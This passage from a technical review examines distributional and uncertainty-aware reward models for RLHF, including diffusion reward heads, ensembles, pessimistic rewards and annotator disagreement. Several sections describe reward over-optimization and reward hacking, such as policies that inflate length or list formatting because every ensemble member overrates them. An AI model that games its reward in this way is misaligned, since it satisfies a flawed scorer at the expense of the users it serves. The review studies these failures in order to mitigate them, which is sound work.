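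2. A small gating network reads the prompt and decides how much weight each attribute gets. It learns from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the mean of the combined distribution.

QRM combines the attributes one quantile level at a time, taking a weighted average of their 0.05-quantiles, then of their 0.10-quantiles, and so on. This does not produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls the result one. If a response certainly scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, an equal mixture has peaks at 0 and 1, whereas averaging the quantiles equally gives a single peak at 0.5. Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, but the averaged one no longer shows the conflict between the attributes, which is the kind of conflict that made the low quantile useful in the jailbreak test.

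On RewardBench, QRM scored 91.2 using only the mean of its predicted reward distribution. The closest comparison is ArmoRM, which scored 90.8. It also combines attribute ratings with a gating network but predicts a single number for each attribute. The Llama-3 reward model that QRM started from scored 83.6, so nearly all of the 7.6-point improvement probably came from the ratings and the gating network. Predicting quantiles accounts for at most the remaining 0.4 points.

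Dorka suspected that QRM handles conflicting annotations better, but left it to future work to train on raw, conflicting labels for the same response. The quantile layers instead learn how ratings vary among responses for which the frozen network produces similar representations. That spread combines disagreement with any other variation the linear layers cannot predict.

Dorka also trained two chatbot policies, one on QRM's mean and one on a risk-sensitive score that gives extra weight to low rewards. Both reached a similar mean reward, but the risk-sensitive policy had higher rewards at the low quantiles (0.05 to 0.25). Because QRM itself produced these estimates, they show that the policy improved the score it was trained on, but they don't show whether people would find fewer of its responses bad.

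### A diffusion model as the reward head

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, replaced the output layer with a diffusion model (DRM), which can represent a distribution of any shape. During training, the algorithm adds random noise ε to a known rating *r*₀,

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the rating remains. The head learns to predict the noise from $r_t$, the noise level and the language model's representation of the response. To score a new response, it starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which produces one sample of the rating. The main experiments draw 32 samples and average them.

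The head is trained with squared error, so a switch to cross-entropy cannot explain any gain. The language model is frozen, so better features in it cannot explain a gain either, but the head has 12 million parameters and can learn its own features.

DRM-Multi learned from ratings on 19 attributes, and DRM-Pref learned from comparisons. Since comparisons contain no ratings, the algorithm assigns artificial targets of 0.5 to the chosen response and −0.5 to the rejected one. With only two possible targets, the probability of being chosen fully determines their distribution. Its two peaks come from the design of the targets and are not evidence of two camps of raters.

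The table compares DRM-Multi's mean score with QRM, ArmoRM and FsfairX, the scalar reward model that supplied DRM's frozen network.

| Benchmark | FsfairX | ArmoRM | QRM | DRM-Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9 | 66.5 | 70.7 | 65.6 |
| PPE Preference | 63.1 | 60.6 | 57.2 | 62.5 |
| PPE Correctness | 61.1 | 61.4 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| RMB | 70.2 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 78.0 |
| RM-Bench | 71.7 | 67.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
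| JudgeBench | 56.6 | 53.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| Average | 64.3 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 66.2 |

Wang and colleagues say that ArmoRM and QRM were matched to DRM in data and base model, and conclude that the reward head caused the improvement. But DRM-Multi's lead depends on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Without RMB, QRM averages 64.7 and DRM-Multi 63.9.

The RMB scores may also come from different tests. RMB includes pairwise comparisons and a harder test in which the model picks the best of several responses. DRM-Multi's 78.0 covers only the pairwise comparisons and is 14 points above its score on the harder test. The gap is only 4 to 9 points for the other models with both scores, many of which come from an earlier paper. This suggests that their RMB scores may average the two tests. On the harder test alone, DRM-Multi leads ArmoRM by 7.1 points instead of 13.4.

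The models differ in other ways too. The QRM version in the table has Llama 3.1 in its name, while DRM is based on Llama 3. DRM's head is a small transformer, whereas ArmoRM and QRM use linear layers for the attributes. Comparing DRM with a version whose transformer head is the same size but predicts only the mean would show whether predicting the distribution matters or only the larger head does.

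### Sampling settings and accuracy

DRM's scores also depend on how it samples. At each step, the head predicts the noise once with the response and once without it, then exaggerates the difference by a factor ω:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(\varepsilon_{\text{with}} - \varepsilon_{\text{without}})$$

When ω = 1, samples come from the distribution the head has learned for that response. Wang and colleagues used ω = 7, which distorts the distribution. On RewardBench 2, this raised DRM-Multi's score from 57.6 to 65.6.

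Taking more denoising steps should usually reproduce the learned distribution more faithfully, but increasing the number from 10 to 100 lowered the benchmark score to 49.4. This makes it less likely that an accurate distribution explains the high scores.

DRM-Multi's score on the same benchmark rose from 56.5 with one sample to 65.6 with 32. Wang and colleagues present this as a way to gain precision by using more computation, which scalar models can't do. But much of the gain may come from averaging out randomness that the sampling introduced, and a scalar model has no such randomness.

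### Tests against repeated human ratings

HelpSteer2 contains several people's ratings of each response on a scale from 0 to 4, so researchers can compare a predicted distribution with the actual ratings. Wang and colleagues found that 43% of responses had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, and 24% had both low and high ratings.

They measured how far DRM-Multi's distributions were from the human ones. A simple baseline, which they call the empirical prior, predicts the same overall distribution of ratings for every response. Lower distances are better:

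| Rating | Distance measure | DRM-Multi | Same distribution for every response | Single-number prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 | 1.032 |
| Helpfulness | Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.254 |
| Correctness | Wasserstein | 0.846 | 1.019 | 0.995 |
| Correctness | Jensen–Shannon | 0.251 | 0.224 | 0.415 |

The Jensen–Shannon measure compares the probabilities of each rating and, unlike the Wasserstein distance, ignores how far apart the ratings are. By this measure, DRM was closest to the human ratings on helpfulness, but the overall distribution was closer on correctness. DRM's lower Wasserstein distances could simply mean that it predicts each response's average rating better. Comparing DRM with a baseline that predicts each response's mean rating but uses the same spread for every response would test whether DRM has learned which responses are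 controversial.

The number of peaks in DRM's predicted helpfulness ratings provides more direct evidence. DRM predicted multiple peaks for 38% of responses on which people's ratings differed by at most one point, 55% of those on which they differed by at least two, and 63% of those that received both low and high ratings. Multiple peaks are therefore associated with disagreement, but only weakly. These figures imply that people differed by at least two points on about 53% of responses with multiple predicted peaks, compared with 43% of all responses.

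### Using the tail and training a policy

To test the tail of the reward distribution, Wang and colleagues scored each response as μ − 0.4σ, its mean reward minus 0.4 standard deviations, and had the model pick the highest-scoring of several responses to each prompt. This improved accuracy over ranking by the mean in every setting, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. On PPE Correctness with 32 responses per prompt, the gain was 0.16 points, or about four prompts out of 2,555.

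This effect is much smaller than the one in the jailbreak test, for three likely reasons. The penalty is milder, since in a normal distribution μ − 0.4σ is roughly the 0.34-quantile. PPE Correctness measures whether an answer is right, so a conflict between criteria matters less. DRM also averages its 19 attributes within each sample before measuring the spread, so helpfulness and safety can cancel out.

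The distribution seemed more useful for deciding when not to answer. Skipping the 30% of decisions that were most uncertain raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 2.8 points on PPE Correctness and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB. But a scalar model can also skip decisions when two scores are close. Without that baseline, the result does not show that the shape of the distribution helped.

Wang and colleagues also trained chatbots with PPO, using DRM's mean as the reward. The chatbot trained with DRM scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 with FsfairX as the reward model and 71.5 with ArmoRM. On Arena-Hard v2, a harder benchmark, the scores were 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0, in the same order. PPO never used the tail of DRM's predicted distribution, so any benefit came from training the reward model differently. The differences are small, and the results have no error bars.

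### Model size and starting point

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of measuring model uncertainty rather than disagreement. Two use ensembles. One of these trains several output heads on a frozen language model, and the other trains several sets of small adjustments throughout the network. The third method randomly switches off part of the network and measures how much the score changes. The fourth is a Bayesian linear head, which estimates how well the data determine its weights.

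Reward scores have no natural zero, so the members of an ensemble can agree on every comparison while their scores are far apart. The ensemble would then show large uncertainty where there is none. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training penalty that keeps scores near zero.

Each method produces an interval for every response's reward. A prediction is confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. With accuracy *w*, a confident and correct share *C*₊, and a confident but wrong share *C*₋, the overall ranking score is

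$$\frac{C_+}{w+0.2(1-w)} - \frac{C_-}{(1-w)+0.2w}$$

A model that is right 80% of the time, confidently right 60% of the time and confidently wrong 5% of the time scores 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.57.

The experiments used three training datasets and models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently best. Model size and initialization mattered most, although the gains from size diminished. The methods that kept the language model frozen benefited especially from starting with a model already trained to predict rewards.

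This matters for the comparisons above because a difference between two reward heads may come from their starting models. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark table, two distributional models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 averaged 60.1 and 67.0. The lower score belonged to a version of QRM, which did worse than the much smaller QRM even though both predict quantiles. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies, so it cannot show which measure of uncertainty would work best for training them.

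### Text generation as an auxiliary task

In games, extra predictions can teach a network better features. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested an auxiliary task for reward models that doesn't involve the distribution of rewards. They were concerned that gradients from a new, randomly initialized reward head damage the language model's existing features.

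Their model keeps the original text-generation head alongside the reward head. Both use the same features, and training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The model is trained with two losses. The first is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second, in its simplest version, falls as the model gives a higher probability to the text of the chosen response. After training, only the reward head supplies the score.

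The table shows accuracy for a two-billion-parameter model. In each cell, the first number is for training on 400,000 comparisons and the second for 40,000. The last two columns are for prompts and responses that differ from the training data.

| Model | Same source as training data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model | 63.8 / 63.9 | 66.4 / 68.6 | 69.5 / 68.2 |
| Ordinary reward model | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 |
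| Three-model ensemble | 72.8 / 69.9 | 76.8 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 71.1 |
| With text-generation loss | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 |

The auxiliary loss helped most on unfamiliar data and when comparisons were scarce. On HHH-Alignment, which tests judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the model trained with this loss on 40,000 comparisons beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000.

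Yang and colleagues also tried text losses that use both the chosen and the rejected response, and these helped too. They attribute the benefits to less distortion of the original features and less overfitting, but the accuracy figures do not separate these two effects.

An Atari network starts from random weights, so an auxiliary task has to help it learn features. A pretrained language model already has useful features, which the task may mainly preserve. The result therefore supports using auxiliary losses in reward models, but it isn't evidence that predicting more about the reward improves the features.

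Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to that idea, because their distributional losses trained the language model as well as the head. If this had produced better features, the means of the predicted distributions should have ranked responses more accurately. Helpfulness accuracy was 68.4% and 66.2% for the two distributional models, against 68.2% for the standard one.

In a later benchmark comparison by Wang and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter scalar model trained with Yang and colleagues' method averaged 65.4, within a point of DRM-Multi. A scalar reward model can therefore come close to the diffusion model's results, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the auxiliary loss because the models' training data differed.

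### HL-Gauss on human ratings

No published work seems to compare HL-Gauss with MSE in a reward model trained on ratings. The evidence from ordinary regression, where the targets are also fixed numbers, favors HL-Gauss. HL-Gauss is less sensitive to outliers than MSE, which may help with ratings. Imani and colleagues found that this was not its only advantage, because it also beat absolute error, a loss that is robust to outliers, on three datasets. They also found that the shape of the smoothing matters. Spreading some probability evenly over all bins made predictions worse on every dataset, partly because it shifts the mean.

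HL-Gauss also shifts the target's mean near the ends of its range, which matters because many ratings fall there. With bins at 1 to 5 and the usual smoothing, a rating of 5 becomes a target with a mean of about 4.63. Adding bins beyond both ends would avoid this.

Repeated ratings of each response would allow the same test that HL-Gauss made possible on Atari. Three copies of a language model could learn from the same responses: one with MSE on the average rating, one with HL-Gauss centered on that average, and one with cross-entropy on the actual distribution of ratings. All three would rank responses by their predicted means. If HL-Gauss beat MSE, the gain would come from the change of output layer and loss. If the actual distribution improved results further, that would show that the pattern of disagreement among raters helps the model learn. Ranking responses by a low quantile of the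 third model's predicted distribution, instead of its mean, would then measure how much the tail adds.

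## Penalising uncertain rewards during policy training

In Atari, the game supplies the score, so an agent that overrates an action tries it, collects less than it predicted, and lowers its estimate. A reward model's errors aren't corrected this way, because its score is the only reward the policy receives. When the reward model overrates a response, the policy learns to write more responses like that one, and the reward model usually stays fixed during policy training.

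Training also selects for overrated responses. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The response with the highest score is overrated by about 2.5 on average, and a policy that searches many more responses can find larger errors. The spread of a predicted reward could therefore be useful in a way it was not for C51, because developers can lower the score wherever the prediction is uncertain, so that the policy gains less from exploiting possible errors.

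### How far learned and true rewards diverge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of them. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

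The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. This is reward over-optimization. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

where the constants depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the original policy, so it worked much like stopping early.

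Simple random noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would on average rise half as fast as the proxy score and never decline. A decline requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves away from the responses in the training data.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of data changes these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the true reward can improve by at most

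$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise this limit, so the right amount of optimization depends on how much data the reward model learned from.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (*M*). The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log *M*), which rises by only 40% when the data grow 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, against 80.3% for √*M*. But log *M* explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish it from √(log *M*). They also found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a developer working with real people would not have.

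### Deriving a pessimistic reward

PPO maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy. If the reward for each response has a distribution *p*, this objective uses only its mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a more cautious score by imagining an adversary who can replace *p* with a worse distribution *Q*. The adversary pays β for each unit of KL divergence between the two:

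$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

To find the minimum, define a distribution *Q*\* that gives extra weight to low rewards:

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log Z$$

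The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero when *Q* = *Q*\*. The pessimistic reward is therefore

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

This formula is known as the entropic risk measure. Three simpler rules for combining the scores of several reward models follow from it:

- **Mean.** When β is very large, changing the distribution costs the adversary too much, so *Q* stays at *p*.
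- **Minimum.** As β approaches 0, changes become almost free, and the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score.
- **Mean minus variance.** Expanding the logarithm gives μ − σ²/(2β) plus further terms that depend on skew and other features of the shape. Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of *p*. Dropping the further terms gives the variance rule, which is exact for a normal distribution.

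If eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0, the mean score is 0.8 and the population variance is 0.16.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

At β = 0.5, the adversary raises the probability of a 0 from 20% to 65%. This lowers the expected reward to 0.35, and the adversary's penalty adds 0.24, for a total of 0.59. At β = 0.05, the exact value is close to the minimum of 0, but the variance rule gives −0.80, which is below every model's score. The rule would rank this response below one that all ten models score 0, even though no model gives that other response a higher score.

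Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default, because ensembles are usually small. Even a variance estimate from five models has a relative error of about 71%, and the further terms are harder to estimate. They also note that a single low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small. The example suggests limiting their advice to cases where the penalty is small compared with the range of the scores.

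Pessimism here is an assumption that does not follow from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version in which both minus signs become plus signs, so uncertainty raises the score, to 0.91 in the example at β = 0.5. The argument for the pessimistic version is that training pushes the policy toward responses whose predicted rewards are too high.

### Experiments with ensembles

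Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the three rules in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which annotators disagree.

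With best-of-*n* sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. The minimum and variance rules prevented over-optimization in both cases. The mean did not prevent it when labels were flipped, because one model's large overestimate can still raise the average.

Over-optimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

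These experiments also cast doubt on using one β for both the KL penalty and pessimism, as Hahami and colleagues do for simplicity. In one PPO experiment, Coste and colleagues multiplied the variance by 0.1 and used a KL penalty of 0.01. With a shared β of 0.01, the variance multiplier would be 1/(2β) = 50 rather than 0.1. Hahami and colleagues allow the two settings to differ, but that requires choosing the degree of pessimism separately.

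In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human-labeled comparisons and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

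The table shows how often summaries chosen with three-billion-parameter reward models beat those of the original policy, according to a larger reward model. Both ensembles average their members' scores.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Coste and colleagues had varied only the fine-tuning, but varying the pretraining helped more. The choice of rule for combining rewards mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

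### Errors that all the models share

Even the more varied ensembles did not stop reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward. About 8% of the responses in a chatbot's training data were formatted as lists, but after PPO training against an ensemble, about half of the chatbot's responses were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so the hacking was hard to detect from their scores.

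Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way when responses are far from the training data. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports a related weakness in two baseline ensembles, which showed about the same uncertainty in every domain, including unfamiliar ones.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit mathematically. Suppose each of *J* models makes an error *c* + *uⱼ*, where *c* is common to all of them and the *uⱼ* are independent with equal variance. Then

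$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{spread}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where the spread is the variance of the models' scores for one response. With five models, a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.25 give an average spread of 0.2 and an error variance of 1.05. With no shared error and an individual variance of 1, the spread is 0.8 but the error variance is only 0.2. The ensemble with the smaller spread is much less reliable.

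No formula based only on the reward models' scores can detect an error that all the models share. If every model adds a point for lists, the scores are the same as they would be if lists deserved the extra point. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality, but random mistakes in that measure also look like an error shared by all the models. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors can solve this problem, and they suggest pairing an exact checker with a separate judge.

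### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A system can replace an uncertain score with a better one instead of lowering it. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), Xu, Lu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to compare pairs of responses. Its estimate of uncertainty increases with a pair's distance from the training data. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that reasons before judging.

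As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table gives accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks. RM-Bench is harder, partly because its responses differ in style in ways that can mislead a reward model.

| Benchmark | No judge | About 43% of pairs, at random | About 43% of pairs, by uncertainty | Judge for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
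| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty estimate therefore identified pairs on which the judge was especially useful. The gains were smaller in policy training. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, a policy trained without the judge won 28.1% of comparisons. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were chosen at random. On MT-Bench, random selection did slightly better when the fewest pairs were sent to the judge, so the advantage of selecting by uncertainty is not firmly established for policy training.

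A measure based on distance from the training data might flag a response that every ensemble member overrates, if the response is far enough from that data. Xu and colleagues did not test this on known shared errors. The judge may also have flaws that the policy can learn to exploit.

Their method uses only model uncertainty to decide when to call the judge. They reason that a judge may add little when people truly disagree, since a more accurate prediction would not remove the disagreement. If the judge rates a pair as a tie, the policy gets no reward for preferring either response.

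### When the spread comes from people

Some methods also discount rewards when annotators disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers the reward when an ensemble's value estimates vary or when annotators' ratings do. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. It assumes that the learned reward is less accurate where annotators disagree more, which is plausible if they are all estimating the same quantity with some noise. But the experiments used simulated annotators, and if real people want different things, there may be no single true reward to estimate.

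Critics object that such penalties treat minority and contested views as mistakes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that annotators can disagree because a text is ambiguous or because their values differ. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared ways of handling disagreement in training data. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity of the model's responses by 0.242 relative to a control model, while using only unanimous ratings lowered it by 0.039. Requiring unanimity probably also left less data to train on, so the loss of minority views may not explain the whole gap.

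*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predict similar score gaps whether annotators agree or disagree on a comparison. Without the penalty, the policy then learns to favor one side of a dispute as strongly as it would favor a response that nearly everyone prefers.

Defenders of the penalty can reply that it sometimes protects a minority from serious harm. To show cases where it does and doesn't, the table compares the response that includes the grant information, from the earlier college-admissions example, with another that has the same mean and variance but harms a minority. Leaving either response out is worth 0 to everyone.

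| | Grant information | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on 20% of people | +10 | −7.6 |
| Effect on 80% of people | −1 | +3.4 |
| Mean | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Exact formula, β = 5 | −0.02 | −1.39 |
| Minimum | −1 | −7.6 |

All three cautious rules reject the harmful response, which the mean would accept. But they also reject the grant information, although the exact formula does so only narrowly. The variance rule does not distinguish between the two responses, because it penalises a large benefit to a few people as much as a large harm. The low quantile that helped against jailbreaks does not have this particular flaw, because it ignores the size of the benefits.

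The answer also depends on which outcome counts as zero for each person. Suppose the low-income students are at −10 without the grant information and 0 with it, while the other students are at 0 without it and −1 with it. Everyone gains or loses as much from the information as before, so their choices would be the same. But under all three cautious rules, the information is now included, because leaving it out has the worst outcome.

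Comparisons cannot show which description is right. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a rule for combining people's rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits their preferences only if it is a weighted average, possibly with a constant added. The minimum, the variance rule and the exact formula are not weighted averages, so using them across people requires knowing more about how well off each person is.

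A developer who wants to prevent serious harm can instead define it directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, with protecting the worst-off person as a special case. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes another approach, which trains a separate reward model for each group and improves the result for the group that fares worst. This can protect minority views, but someone still has to decide which groups count and how to compare their scores.

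The effect of penalising spread in reward scores depends on why the scores differ. If ten reward models estimate one person's judgment and two give a low score, at least some of the ten are wrong, and lowering the score guards against an error that more data could correct. If the ten scores come from ten people, all of them may be right about their own interests, and lowering the score gives the two dissatisfied people more influence than an average would.

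An ensemble does not cleanly separate model uncertainty from real disagreement among labellers. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, the variance among their models was much higher from the start of policy training. Real disagreement could have a similar effect when data are limited, so a penalty meant for model uncertainty may also fall on contested responses. More labels from the same population would help to tell the two apart, since only the disagreement would remain. To handle that disagreement, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers report any limits they impose, who chose those limits, and whether the limits suppress some groups' views more than others'.
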